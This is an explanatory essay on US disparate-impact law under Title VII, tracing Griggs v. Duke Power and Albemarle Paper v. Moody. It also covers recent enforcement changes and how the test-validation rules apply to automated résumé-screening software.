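# Griggs v. Duke Power and disparate impact: how US law judges hiring tests, and what follows for automated decision systems

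## Title VII and its two kinds of discrimination claim

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main US federal law against job discrimination. It forbids employers to discriminate based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and it recognizes two kinds of violation. Disparate treatment is intentionally treating someone worse because of one of those traits. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice, such as a written test that every applicant takes, disproportionately harms a protected group and the employer cannot adequately justify the practice, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991, and rejected applicants now use it to challenge hiring software.

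The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces Title VII against private employers. The current text, which appears in the EEOC's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, applies to any employer that had at least fifteen employees in twenty or more weeks of the current or previous year. State and local governments and employers' agents count as employers, while Indian tribes and tax-exempt private clubs do not. Unions and employment agencies have parallel duties. A separate section covers federal agencies, and other statutes cover age and disability discrimination.

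### The two halves of section 703(a)

Section 703(a) contains the basic prohibition in two paragraphs. Paragraph (a)(1) covers an employer's actions against a particular person. It makes it unlawful to turn someone down for a job, fire someone, or "discriminate against any individual" in pay or working conditions because of that person's race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Paragraph (a)(2) makes it unlawful to "limit, segregate, or classify" employees or applicants in any way that would "deprive or tend to deprive any individual of employment opportunities" because of the same traits. A test with a pass mark classifies people, and "tend to deprive" refers to the effect on them. Paragraph (a)(2) originally covered only employees. Congress added "or applicants for employment" in 1972, according to the notes in GovInfo's *§ 2000e–2*, the official US Code version of section 703.

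Title VII does not define "discriminate", and the phrase "disparate impact" did not appear in it until 1991. Lawyers have therefore argued over whether the text created this kind of liability or the Supreme Court invented it. Belton (2005), in *Title VII at Forty*, argued that the text created it, because if Congress had wanted to forbid only intentional discrimination, it could have stopped at (a)(1). He answered critics who called the theory the Court's invention by noting that the Equal Protection Clause does not mention "purposeful discrimination" either, yet the Court makes plaintiffs prove it. He doubted that the same critics would call that requirement an invention.

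Belton was not neutral, since he had a leading role in the litigation campaign that produced *Griggs*, as he disclosed. His argument from the text also has a gap. Both (a)(1) and (a)(2) contain the words "because of such individual's race", and a skeptic can read them as requiring a racial motive in both places. The 1991 amendment largely settled the matter for Title VII itself by naming disparate impact as a basis for liability.

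Two other parts of section 703 recur in the cases. Section 703(h) allows an employer to act on the results of a "professionally developed ability test", provided that the test is not "designed, intended or used to discriminate". One dispute in *Griggs* was whether an employer can "use" a test to discriminate without meaning to. Under section 703(j), Title VII does not require an employer to give any group preferential treatment because the group's share of the workforce differs from its share of the population, so an unequal workforce is not by itself a violation.

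### One test, two claims

Suppose a parcel company makes everyone who applies to load trucks take a timed reading test, and 80 of 100 white applicants pass, compared with 40 of 100 Black applicants. The share of a group that passes is its selection rate, so the rates here are 80% and 40%. The gap between them is the test's adverse impact. A Black applicant who failed wants to sue.

She could claim disparate treatment. She would then need evidence of the company's reasons, such as an email in which the hiring manager wrote that he picked the test to keep Black applicants out, or records showing that he accepted white applicants who had failed it. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), which Belton quotes for its definitions of both theories, the Supreme Court called proof of motive "critical" to such a claim but added that a court can sometimes infer the motive from the difference in treatment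 alone. If she proves intentional discrimination, the statute bars the company from defending itself by showing that the test is a good one.

Without the email and the favors, the disparate-treatment claim would probably fail if the manager honestly believed that careful readers make careful loaders and graded everyone alike. The applicant could still claim disparate impact, which the *Teamsters* opinion described as covering neutral practices that "fall more harshly on one group than another" and that business necessity doesn't justify. Her evidence would start with the pass rates, and the manager's intent wouldn't matter. She could also bring both claims in one lawsuit.

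### The three steps

A disparate-impact case today has up to three steps. First, the applicant must identify a particular practice, here the reading test, and show that it causes an adverse impact on a protected group. Showing that the company employs few Black loaders would not normally be enough, because the cause might be the test, the interview, or where the company advertises.

If she succeeds, the company has to show business necessity, meaning that the test is job-related for the position and consistent with the needs of the business. It might show, for example, that loaders who score higher on the reading test send fewer parcels to the wrong city. If the company proves business necessity, the test is lawful at this stage, even though Black applicants pass it at half the white rate.

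The applicant can still win at the third step by showing that the company refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that would serve its needs with less adverse impact. Perhaps a one-hour trial shift predicts misrouted parcels just as well, and 75 of 100 white applicants and 70 of 100 Black applicants pass it. If the company could have used the trial shift but refused, it loses.

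Courts call what the plaintiff must show at the first step her prima facie case. If she doesn't make it, the employer has nothing to justify and the suit ends. The outcome at each step can also depend on the kind of burden a party carries. A burden of production is the duty to bring forward some evidence, which the company could meet by having the manager testify that loaders need to read labels. A burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court that the point is more likely true than not, so a party that carries it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose the company's study of misrouted parcels is small and the experts on each side are equally believable. The company would get past the second step if it carried only a burden of production, but not if it carried the burden of persuasion.

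Under the current statute, the company bears the burdens of both production and persuasion on business necessity. Title VII defines "demonstrate" as meeting both burdens, and it uses that word for the applicant's showing of impact, the company's showing of business necessity, and the applicant's showing of an alternative. Congress set this division in 1991, after the Supreme Court had adopted one more favorable to employers.

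### Where software fits

An automated decision system is software that scores, ranks, recommends or rejects candidates. A typical hiring system first parses the text of each résumé into fields such as job titles, skills and years of experience. It then computes a score from the fields, either by fixed rules (two points for a forklift license) or with a statistical model that has learned from past applicants' records which features went with getting the job or doing well in it. It ranks the applicants by score, and a cutoff determines who goes on, such as the top fifty or everyone above 70. The others may get a rejection email although no person has read their applications. If Black applicants score lower, it can be very hard to find anyone who intended it. The vendor's engineers may never have seen this employer's applicants, the recruiter may have chosen only the cutoff, and a fitting procedure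 set the model's weights. A model that never receives anyone's race can still reward or penalize things correlated with race, such as a home address. Someone could build in a filter on purpose, which would be ordinary disparate treatment, but without evidence of that, a plaintiff is left with disparate impact. Manasturean's *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* describes this outcome in a suit against the software company Workday, where the judge dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination and let the disparate-impact claim proceed.

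### Who can sue

Before suing under Title VII, a worker must file a charge, a sworn written complaint, with the EEOC. She must file within 180 days after the practice she objects to, or generally within 300 days if she started with a state or local agency. The EEOC notifies the employer and investigates, and if it finds reasonable cause to believe the charge, it must try to settle the matter informally. An EEOC commissioner can also file a charge.

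If settlement fails, the EEOC may sue a private company itself. It may not sue a state or a city, so it refers those cases to the Attorney General, and the Justice Department decides whether to bring them.

The worker can also sue regardless of either agency's view of her case. If the EEOC dismisses her charge, or if 180 days pass without a government lawsuit or a settlement that includes her, the agency must send her a notice called a right-to-sue letter. She then has 90 days to sue the employer. A court that finds a violation can forbid the practice and order the employer to hire her with back pay, and it may make the employer pay her lawyers' and expert witnesses' fees.

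In its early years, Title VII was enforced mainly through private suits. It took effect in July 1965, and until 1972 the EEOC could investigate and persuade but could not sue employers. Belton recounts how the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law firm, sent students and community workers to Black churches and businesses to explain the new law. By the end of 1965, the Fund had helped workers file nearly a thousand charges. Its lawyers and cooperating private attorneys across the South then chose cases that would establish what the statute meant. Employment tests were among their main targets.

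Private plaintiffs again have little federal help in disparate-impact cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to "deprioritize" enforcing disparate-impact liability, as the law firm Benesch notes. That September the EEOC told its staff to close, by the end of the month, nearly all pending charges based solely on unintentional discrimination, and to send right-to-sue letters by October 31, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). Leah Cross, a worker whose charge the agency had closed, challenged the policy in court. The judge dismissed her case in November 2025, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Cross v. U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* records. He held that closing the investigation had not caused her the kind of injury she needed to sue the agency, and noted that she could still sue her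 former employer directly.

In June 2025, the EEOC also asked a court to dismiss its own disparate-impact suit against the convenience-store chain Sheetz over the screening of applicants' criminal records. It asked the court to delay the dismissal by at least 60 days so that affected people could hire lawyers and intervene. A worker named Kenni Miller had applied to intervene the day before the EEOC's request. The court had not ruled on Miller's application by October 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Sheetz, Inc*.

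Such suits can continue because a president can tell agencies which cases to bring but cannot amend a statute. Agencies cannot amend one either, so disparate impact remains in section 703 despite two steps they have taken since. The Justice Department accused the EEOC of breaking civil rights law with its own hiring guidelines, as reported in CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers* (2026), and a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

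The EEOC can still affect private suits in one way, by issuing a written interpretation or opinion. Under section 713(b), an employer escapes liability if it proves that it acted in good faith and relied on such a document. A formal opinion that a particular hiring practice was lawful might support this defense, but an instruction to close files probably would not, because it doesn't approve any particular practice.

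The EEOC's own lawsuits reach few employers. Littler (2026), a law firm that represents employers, counted about 97 lawsuits on substantive issues of any kind in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, a number similar to the year before. The agency's investigations are harder to replace than its lawsuits. While it investigates a charge, the EEOC has the right to copy the employer's relevant records, and a disparate-impact case depends on records of who applied, who passed and who got the job. A rejected applicant usually knows only her own result. She can demand the other records once she has sued, but by then she needs a lawyer, and often a statistician, who will wait to be paid until the case is decided. The EEOC has also lost much of its own expertise by eliminating the jobs of many of its statisticians and labor economists. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) calls these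 specialists critical to claims of unintentional discrimination by AI hiring tools.

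## Griggs v. Duke Power: tests must relate to the job

*Griggs* began at Duke Power's Dan River Steam Station, a power plant in Draper, North Carolina. The plant employed 95 people, 14 of them Black, in five departments. Coal Handling unloaded, weighed and crushed the coal. Operations ran the boilers and turbines, Maintenance looked after the machinery, and Laboratory and Test analyzed water and coal samples and kept the gauges accurate. The Labor Department cleaned, collected garbage and mixed mortar.

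Until 1965 Duke openly kept its Black workers in the Labor department. The top wage there was $1.565 an hour, while the lowest wage anywhere else in the plant was $1.705, according to the Fourth Circuit's appeals ruling, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1970). Top wages in the other departments ran from $3.18 to $3.65. Belton, one of the workers' lawyers, recalls that the plant also had racially separate locker rooms, showers and drinking fountains.

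### The diploma and the tests

In 1955, Duke began requiring a high school diploma for new hires in every department except Labor, and for transfers from Coal Handling to the three "inside" departments (Operations, Maintenance, and Laboratory and Test). White employees hired earlier without diplomas kept their jobs and continued to be promoted. When the company stopped reserving the other departments for white workers in 1965, it required a diploma for transfers out of Labor. This account comes from the Supreme Court's opinion, reproduced on FindLaw.

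On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, Duke began requiring new employees outside Labor to have passing scores on two tests as well as a diploma. The tests were the Wonderlic Personnel Test, a 12-minute test of general intelligence, and the 30-minute Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test. In September, after workers in Coal Handling asked for a way out of their department, Duke let existing employees without diplomas, including those in Labor, transfer if they passed both tests. The passing scores, 20 on the Wonderlic and 39 on the Bennett, were close to the median for high school graduates. About half of all graduates would have failed, so the tests were harder to satisfy than the diploma requirement they replaced for existing employees.

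Thirteen of the 14 Black workers filed charges with the EEOC in March 1966. Company officials told the agency's investigators that Duke had based promotions on test results, not race, for the past ten years (Garrow, 2014, *Toward a Definitive History of Griggs v. Duke Power Co*). The investigators judged this "completely false". Two days later, a Duke vice president ordered all the company's plants to end segregated locker rooms. In August, a high school graduate who had worked in the Labor Department since 1953 became the first Black worker to move out of it. The EEOC failed to negotiate a settlement, and in October the thirteen sued. They listed Willie Griggs first because he was the youngest and presumably had the least to fear from being fired.

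### Two courts find no intent to discriminate

The trial, in February 1968, took less than a day. The plaintiffs' expert was Richard Barrett, an industrial psychologist whom Belton had recruited that week after the original witness dropped out. Barrett said an employer choosing a test should analyze the job's tasks and the skills they require, pick a test that suits those skills, and then check people's scores against their job performance.

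Duke had done no formal study of this kind before adopting its requirements. Its expert, the psychologist Dannie Moffie, had watched employees at work and concluded that a high school education would give people the ability and judgment the skilled jobs required. He testified that the two tests were valid because they showed whether someone had the intelligence and mechanical ability of a typical high school graduate. A study comparing the tests with the jobs at Dan River had begun in 1966, but nobody had finished it.

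Judge Eugene Gordon ruled for Duke that September. He found that the company's open discrimination had ended and held that Title VII did not cover its lingering effects. He required proof of intentional discrimination and thought the workers had not supplied it. He also found that Duke had never meant the tests to measure ability to do a particular job, but he thought this did not matter because section 703(h) protected any professionally developed test.

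The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed part of this ruling in January 1970. All three judges ruled for six workers without diplomas who had joined the Labor Department before 1955. White men with no more schooling had gone into the better departments in those years and never faced the new requirements, so the court ordered Duke to waive the requirements for the six. It denied relief to four other workers without diplomas, whom Duke had hired after 1955. The remaining three plaintiffs had diplomas or the equivalent by then. Judge Herbert Boreman wrote for the majority that each of the four had taken his job "with his eyes wide open". He accepted that Duke had a genuine business purpose and no intent to discriminate against them. Duke had adopted the diploma rule nine years before the Civil Rights Act, applied it to white coal handlers too, and paid most of the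 cost for employees who went back to finish high school.

Judge Simon Sobeloff dissented on the claims of the four employees. He did not accuse Duke of designing its rules to evade Title VII, but he thought its intent was irrelevant, because a man turned down for a job "does not care" whether the employer disliked his skin color or used a procedure with the same effect. Sobeloff thought the court should ask whether the business needed the requirements, and he found only the company's word that it did. He noted that someone with a fifth-grade education who already worked in an inside department could transfer to another and be promoted as far as his ability allowed, without a test or a diploma. That was hard to reconcile with a belief that the work required a high school education.

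Sobeloff also borrowed the idea of "freezing" from voting cases. Some Southern officials had kept Black citizens off the voter rolls for years and then introduced a harder registration test for all new applicants. White voters already on the rolls stayed there, and the new test kept most Black citizens out, even if officials graded it fairly. Courts had struck down such tests. Federal judges had since applied the same reasoning to seniority rules at a Philip Morris cigarette factory and a Louisiana paper mill, and Sobeloff applied it to Duke's requirements.

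George Cooper, a law professor who wrote most of the plaintiffs' briefs, at first opposed going to the Supreme Court because he thought the trial record was weak. Sobeloff's dissent convinced the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to try. Of the justices whose votes Garrow could trace, only Chief Justice Warren Burger opposed hearing the case. At the justices' private conference, he called it "difficult and close" and said that an employer has a right to test for more than a particular job. He then wrote the opinion himself and followed Sobeloff closely. The Court ruled for the workers 8–0 on March 8, 1971, with Justice William Brennan taking no part.

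### Burger's argument

Burger took the purpose of Title VII to be removing barriers that had favored white employees. An employer therefore could not keep a practice that would "freeze" the results of earlier discrimination, even if the practice was neutral on its face and the employer meant no harm.

Burger then turned to the requirements' effects. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had completed high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate EEOC case, 58% of white people and 6% of Black people had passed a set of tests that included the Wonderlic and the Bennett. Burger linked these gaps to the inferior segregated schools the plaintiffs had attended.

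None of these figures described Duke's own applicants. The census covered men across the state, many of whom would never have applied to a power plant. The EEOC's pass rates came from a larger set of tests, so they do not show how many people would have passed the two that Duke used. The plant itself had only 14 Black employees when the suit began, three of whom had finished high school. The Court could accept such rough evidence because all the appeals judges had agreed that white people did far better on Duke's requirements.

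Duke's main defense was its good faith. Burger did not dispute the company's good faith, and he counted its help with tuition in its favor. But he wrote that good intent "does not redeem" procedures that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and do not measure ability to do the job. Congress had aimed Title VII at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

Under Griggs, a requirement with an adverse impact can still be lawful. "The touchstone is business necessity", Burger wrote, meaning that a practice that excludes Black workers is unlawful unless it is shown to be related to job performance. The employer has the burden of showing that the requirement has "a manifest relationship to the employment in question".

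These phrases don't mean quite the same thing. "Necessity" suggests that the business could not run properly without the test, while a "manifest relationship" might require only evidence that people with higher scores do better work. At oral argument, a lawyer for the US Chamber of Commerce had warned the justices about the difference between a legitimate business purpose and the stricter standard of necessity. Sobeloff chose the stricter standard a few months later in *Robinson v. Lorillard*, reading *Griggs* to require that a practice be necessary to the safe and efficient operation of the business and that no less harmful practice would do as well. Burger's opinion allowed both readings, and employers and workers argued over them for the next twenty years.

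Duke failed on either reading. A vice president had testified that the company thought the requirements would improve the overall quality of its workforce, but it had made no meaningful study of whether they would. Burger pointed to employees who had neither a diploma nor a test score and were doing their jobs well. From July 1965 to November 1966, the share of non-graduates among white employees whom Duke promoted was nearly identical to their share of the white workforce. If diplomas had mattered much to performance, one might expect graduates to have won more than their share of promotions. The comparison is only suggestive, because Duke normally promoted the most senior qualified person, and Burger wrote only that it "suggests the possibility" that the requirements were unnecessary. But Duke had the burden of showing that the requirements were related to the job, and it had no stronger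 evidence that they were.

The company also argued that it promoted from within and needed people who could eventually become supervisors. Burger left open whether an employer that shows a genuine need may test people for the job they would be promoted to next. Duke had not shown that its requirements predicted success in any job.

Burger denied that the ruling favored less qualified workers because of their race. Employers could still use tests, but the tests had to "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

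### Section 703(h) and the Motorola dispute

Duke's other defense was section 703(h), which protects professionally developed tests. Senators wrote this provision because of a case in Illinois. In February 1964, while they were considering the Civil Rights Act, a hearing examiner for the state's fair employment commission ruled against Motorola for giving a general intelligence test to a Black job applicant. The examiner reasoned that the test denied equal opportunity to members of a culturally disadvantaged group. Many people took the ruling to mean that an employer could never use a test on which white applicants did better, even if its business needed one.

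Several senators feared that Title VII would have the same result. Joseph Clark and Clifford Case, who managed the bill, replied in a memorandum that employers could keep genuine qualification tests even if some groups did better on them. John Tower of Texas wanted this in the statute. His first amendment would have protected a professionally developed test "designed to determine or predict" whether someone was "suitable or trainable" for work in the business concerned. Case objected that an employer could then use any test, "whether it was a good test or not", as long as a professional had designed it. The Senate voted the amendment down. Two days later Tower offered the shorter text that is now in section 703(h). Hubert Humphrey, who led the bill's supporters, said that both sides had found it consistent with the purpose of Title VII, and the Senate accepted it.

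Duke read the provision literally, as protecting the Wonderlic and the Bennett because professionals had developed them and the company had not adopted them in order to discriminate. Sobeloff had answered that a test can only be professionally developed for some purpose. A good typing test designed by professionals, for example, is not a professionally developed test for hiring teachers. Frederick Heebe, a Louisiana judge, had pointed out in a ruling four months before *Griggs* that the provision does not protect a test "used to discriminate". He held that an employer uses a test to discriminate if the test greatly favors white applicants and the business does not need it.

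Burger relied mainly on the EEOC. In its 1966 testing guidelines, the agency had interpreted a "professionally developed ability test" as one that fairly measures the knowledge or skills required by a particular job or class of jobs, or the applicant's ability to do that work, and had said that the test-maker's expertise was not enough. In August 1970, after the Supreme Court had agreed to hear *Griggs*, the agency issued stricter guidelines that required employers to have data showing that a test was "predictive of or significantly correlated with important elements of work behavior". Burger wrote that the EEOC's interpretation deserved "great deference", and after reviewing the Senate debate he called it "inescapable" that the agency's demand for job-related tests matched what Congress intended. Section 703(h) could not have protected the diploma requirement anyway, because it covers only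 tests.

Some of the legislative history supports Burger's conclusion, but not enough to make it "inescapable", as he called it. Clark and Case had assured their colleagues that employers could insist on "applicable job qualifications", and Tower had said that his amendment would not legalize discriminatory tests. Humphrey later told the American Psychological Association that section 703(h) did not protect tests irrelevant to the actual job. But Tower had also described his first amendment as protecting "general ability and intelligence tests" of whether people were trainable, which fairly describes the Wonderlic. That draft tied the test to the business as a whole, not to a particular job. Clark and Case had also written that an employer could set his qualifications "as high as he likes". The senators plainly expected tests to relate to the work, but there is much less evidence that they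 meant to require proof for each job or class of jobs.

### Whether the Court read the statute correctly

The wider objection to *Griggs* is that Title VII, as Congress passed it in 1964, prohibited only intentional discrimination. Gail Heriot, a legal scholar, argued in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal* (2020) that the Court had ruled "against the overwhelming weight of the evidence". She also argued that because almost any job qualification has a disparate impact on some race, sex, religion or national origin, the ruling puts nearly every hiring criterion under suspicion and gives the EEOC extraordinary discretion.

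*Title VII's Classification Bar* (Morenoff, 2026) uses Heriot's research on the Senate to make the historical case. No senator defended the Motorola ruling. The dispute ended only when Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, negotiated changes that reassured undecided senators. One change was to section 706(g), which lets a court order a remedy if it finds that an employer "has intentionally engaged in" an unlawful employment practice. Morenoff argues that these senators voted for the bill because they understood this wording to require intentional discrimination. The deal also denied the EEOC power to make binding substantive rules, which makes Burger's "great deference" to the agency harder to defend.

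Morenoff also thinks the original readers of section 703(a)(2), the paragraph about limiting, segregating or classifying workers, took it to forbid sorting people by race wherever the sorting tended to harm them. On that reading, Duke would violate the paragraph by keeping a list of "Black jobs", but not by setting one pass mark for everyone. Burger did not explain in *Griggs* how he read the paragraph. The Court did not tie disparate impact to (a)(2) until 1982, in *Connecticut v. Teal*.

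Defenders read (a)(2) as covering effects, but section 706(g) is harder to reconcile with that reading. Belton concedes that it "strongly supported" Duke's position. In its petition to the Supreme Court, the Legal Defense Fund hinted at an answer by asking about the "intentional use" of tests that excluded Black workers and were unrelated to the jobs. Section 706(g) requires that an employer intentionally engage in an unlawful practice, and Duke certainly meant to give the tests. If giving them was unlawful because of their effects, Duke intentionally engaged in an unlawful practice. This argument fits the words of the section reasonably well, though it fits less well with Morenoff's account of what the undecided senators thought they were getting.

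Another charge, which Garrow traces to the historian Hugh Davis Graham, is that EEOC lawyers knowingly pursued a "radical legal strategy" in defiance of the statute's language. Garrow gives most of the credit for developing the theory to federal judges in the South, above all Sobeloff and the judges in the Philip Morris and paper-mill cases. Belton emphasizes the Legal Defense Fund's litigation campaign. The legal historian Susan Carle, who criticized Graham's account, traced the idea to decades of earlier work by activists and sympathetic regulators. Who developed the theory does not settle whether the statute supports it, because lawyers who set out to expand a statute can still be right about what its words allow.

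The plant's history offers a narrower defense of the ruling. Burger framed the question as whether an employer may use requirements that are unrelated to the job, disqualify Black applicants at a much higher rate, and apply to jobs it had formerly reserved for white people. Duke met all three conditions. When the Chamber of Commerce's lawyer defended the new requirements at oral argument, Justice Thurgood Marshall replied that the company was "not writing on a clean slate". Some later scholars thought the case was one of disguised intentional discrimination, and Donald Horowitz complained in 1977 that the Court had decided the validity of aptitude tests for all employers on facts that made this employer look suspicious. The plant's history is a good reason for ruling against Duke but a weaker reason for applying the same rule to a company that has never segregated anyone, although Burger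 wrote much of his opinion in terms that cover such a company.

Congress did not reject the rule when it amended Title VII in 1972 or in 1991. Before the 1972 amendments, a House committee reported that experts now described job discrimination in terms of "systems" and "effects" and not only intentional wrongs. The committee called *Griggs* a "striking example", and the Supreme Court later cited its report as proof that Congress had endorsed the ruling. In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute. Morenoff argues, as he did in a 2025 article for the Federalist Society, that the 1991 change still did not create liability, because Congress left the prohibitions in section 703(a) as they were.

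That reply is hard to reconcile with the 1991 text, which sets out how a plaintiff establishes an unlawful practice "based on disparate impact". It would be odd for Congress to write rules for proving a violation that didn't exist. The critics have a serious argument about what senators expected in 1964, but since 1991 liability has not depended on whether Burger judged those expectations correctly. The current dispute is more about how far liability extends. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, would limit it to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

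### Tests and college degrees

Another criticism of *Griggs* is that it pushed employers from tests to college degrees. A short intelligence test costs little, but after 1971 employers who used one might have to pay for a study of the test and defend the test in court. They could instead hire only graduates and rely on colleges' selection. On this account, applicants now spend years and a great deal of money on degrees to prove what a 12-minute test could have shown.

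The ruling itself gives employers no reason to switch from tests to credentials. Duke lost on its diploma requirement as well as its tests, and diplomas lack the partial protection that section 703(h) gives to tests. If a degree requirement has an adverse impact, the employer must justify it in the same way. Employers also favored credentials before *Griggs*. Duke adopted its diploma rule ten years before its tests and 16 years before the Supreme Court's decision.

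The argument is stronger if it concerns enforcement. An employer that expects lawsuits over tests but not over degrees will prefer degrees, whatever the law requires. The America First Policy Institute's *Equal Treatment & College Degree Barriers* recommends that federal agencies hold college degrees to the same disparate-impact standards as high school diplomas, which implies that agencies have been more lenient about degrees. The institute, an advocacy group, also wants Congress to abolish disparate impact. Employers did change other practices for fear of being sued. Julius Chambers, who brought the *Griggs* case, later wrote with a colleague that many discriminatory seniority systems, perhaps most, had changed through court orders or because companies and unions feared a lawsuit. Employers also had reason to expect lawsuits over tests. The day after the ruling, Jack Greenberg of the Legal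 Defense Fund told *The Wall Street Journal* that his organization was ready to proceed with "scores of cases" over tests unrelated to the job.

It is plausible that some employers replaced tests with degree requirements because of *Griggs*, but that doesn't show that the case caused much of the growth in those requirements. The number of graduates and the kinds of work available have also changed greatly since 1971, and employers may ask for degrees simply because plenty of applicants have them. Better evidence would compare similar jobs with different exposure to disparate-impact suits, for example at companies just above and just below the size at which Title VII applies. If *Griggs* were the main cause, degree requirements should have grown faster, and testing should have fallen more, at the companies exposed to these suits.

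### Criteria chosen without studying the job

Duke's managers probably believed that high school graduates made better workers. One executive admitted that there was "nothing magic" about the diploma and that it didn't always work, but said the company had felt it was a reasonable requirement. After *Griggs*, a sincere belief isn't enough to justify a requirement that has an adverse impact. The employer needs evidence that the requirement relates to the job.

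A correlation may not be enough to justify a test, because it matters what the scores correlate with. Moffie could show that Wonderlic and Bennett scores corresponded to the ability of a high school graduate, but nobody had shown that the jobs at Dan River required that ability. The tests were therefore a good substitute for a requirement that had no proven connection to the work.

An employer could easily make the same mistake today. Suppose a call center buys software that scores résumés, and the vendor shows that the scores accurately predict which applicants the center's recruiters used to interview. Like the high school diploma in Griggs, being chosen by a recruiter doesn't in itself show that someone can do the job well. If the software rejects Black applicants at a much higher rate, the center would have to show that the people its recruiters chose were better at handling calls. If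 it could show instead that people with higher scores resolved more customers' problems, it would have the kind of evidence that Duke lacked.

*Griggs* does not clearly require an employer to have that evidence on the day it adopts a criterion. Burger criticized Duke for acting without a study, but the company lost because it still could not show a relationship to the job when the case came to court. An employer that adopted a requirement on a hunch might therefore be able to defend it with a sound study done later. *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*, decided four years later, dealt mainly with what counts as a sound study.

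## Albemarle Paper v. Moody: proving that a test is job-related

Albemarle Paper ran a mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, where about 650 people turned raw wood into paper. Workers advanced through "lines of progression", sequences of related jobs within a department, and until 1964 the company reserved the more skilled and better-paid lines for white workers. In 1968 it attached many of the formerly Black lines to the bottom of the white ones. Promotion still depended largely on seniority in the higher jobs, which only white workers had, so the trial judge found that Black workers remained "locked" in the lower ones. The U.S. Supreme Court recounts this history and describes the mill's tests in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975).

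In the 1950s Albemarle began requiring a high school diploma for the skilled ladders. It soon concluded that the diploma did not improve its workforce, but kept the requirement. Later that decade it added the Beta Examination, a test of nonverbal intelligence, and in 1963 the Wonderlic, which Duke Power also used. The official who chose the Wonderlic had used it before and believed it was better researched than any other short verbal test. He did not check whether it worked at the mill, partly because of the cost and because he doubted that employees would cooperate. Applicants for the skilled ladders needed 100 on the Beta and 18, a score taken from national norms, on either of the Wonderlic's two forms.

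After 1964, Black employees could transfer to the skilled job ladders if they passed both tests, but few did. White employees already on those ladders did not have to pass either test. When some of them took the tests, a number in high-ranking jobs failed, with Wonderlic scores as low as 8.

Black workers sued Albemarle in August 1966. The case did not come to trial until July 1971, four months after *Griggs*, and by then the company needed evidence that its tests were related to the work.

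### A study made for the trial

Four months before the trial, the company hired an industrial psychologist. He spent half a day at the mill and designed a concurrent validation study, which plant officials carried out without his supervision. This kind of study compares current employees' test scores with their current job performance, whereas a predictive study tests applicants and later measures how well they do the job.

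They chose ten groups of jobs near the top of nine ladders, grouping jobs by position on the ladder without analyzing the skills required. The study covered 105 workers, four of them Black. Within each group, two supervisors separately compared every worker with each of his coworkers and decided which man did the better job. The supervisors did not know the test scores. The psychologist averaged their rankings and calculated how closely these matched the scores, using the phi coefficient, a measure of correlation that runs from −1 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. He counted a result as statistically significant if chance would produce it no more than five times in 100.

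The results were uneven across the ten groups, as these five show. The figures come from the chart appended to the Supreme Court's opinion. An asterisk marks a significant correlation.

| Job group | Workers | Beta | Wonderlic A | Wonderlic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caustic and lime kiln operators | 8 | 0.25 | 1.00* | 0.47 |
| Recovery and evaporator operators | 12 | 0.64* | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Paper mill stock room | 8 | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
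| Paper mill third to fifth hands | 21 | 0.43 | 0.81* | 0.60* |
| Wood chipping and unloading | 6 | 0.76* | −0.25 | 1.00* |

The Beta had a significant correlation in three of the ten groups. At least one form of the Wonderlic had one in eight groups according to the chart, although the text of the opinion gives the number as seven. Applicants had to pass both tests, but both had significant correlations in only two groups.

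Some of these numbers mean very little because they come from so few workers. Among the six wood-chipping workers, scores on one form of the Wonderlic matched the rankings perfectly, while scores on the other had a slight negative correlation with them, even though the two forms are supposed to be interchangeable. If six workers are split into a higher three and a lower three on both measures, the two splits will match perfectly by chance one time in 20.

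Luck probably doesn't explain all the results, though. Chance alone would make one or two of the chart's 30 correlations significant, and 16 were. The scores were probably related to something the supervisors had in mind. That was enough for the trial judge, who struck down the diploma requirement but found the tests "necessary for the safe and efficient operation of the business". A divided Fourth Circuit reversed him on the tests. In June 1975 the Supreme Court agreed that Albemarle had not proved its case.

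### The faults in the study

Justice Potter Stewart, writing for six justices, judged the study by the EEOC's 1970 guidelines, which Burger had relied on in *Griggs*. The most visible problem was the study's uneven results. Stewart wrote that this "odd patchwork" would not justify testing applicants for all the skilled ladders, even if the study were otherwise sound. The guidelines let an employer extend a test from a studied job to an unstudied one only if the jobs did not differ significantly. Nobody had analyzed the jobs at the mill, so there was no way to tell whether they met this condition.

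A software vendor can hide uneven results like these by reporting one figure for several jobs. Suppose it tests a résumé-scoring model on shop assistants, warehouse loaders and call-center agents together, and finds that people with higher scores perform better. If that relationship comes entirely from the shop assistants, a warehouse that buys the model has no evidence about loaders. The current federal guidelines, reproduced in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), let an employer rely on another organization's study only if the employer shows, by analyzing the jobs, that workers in both places do substantially the same main tasks. Promotional literature, the seller's credentials and the number of other customers don't count as evidence.

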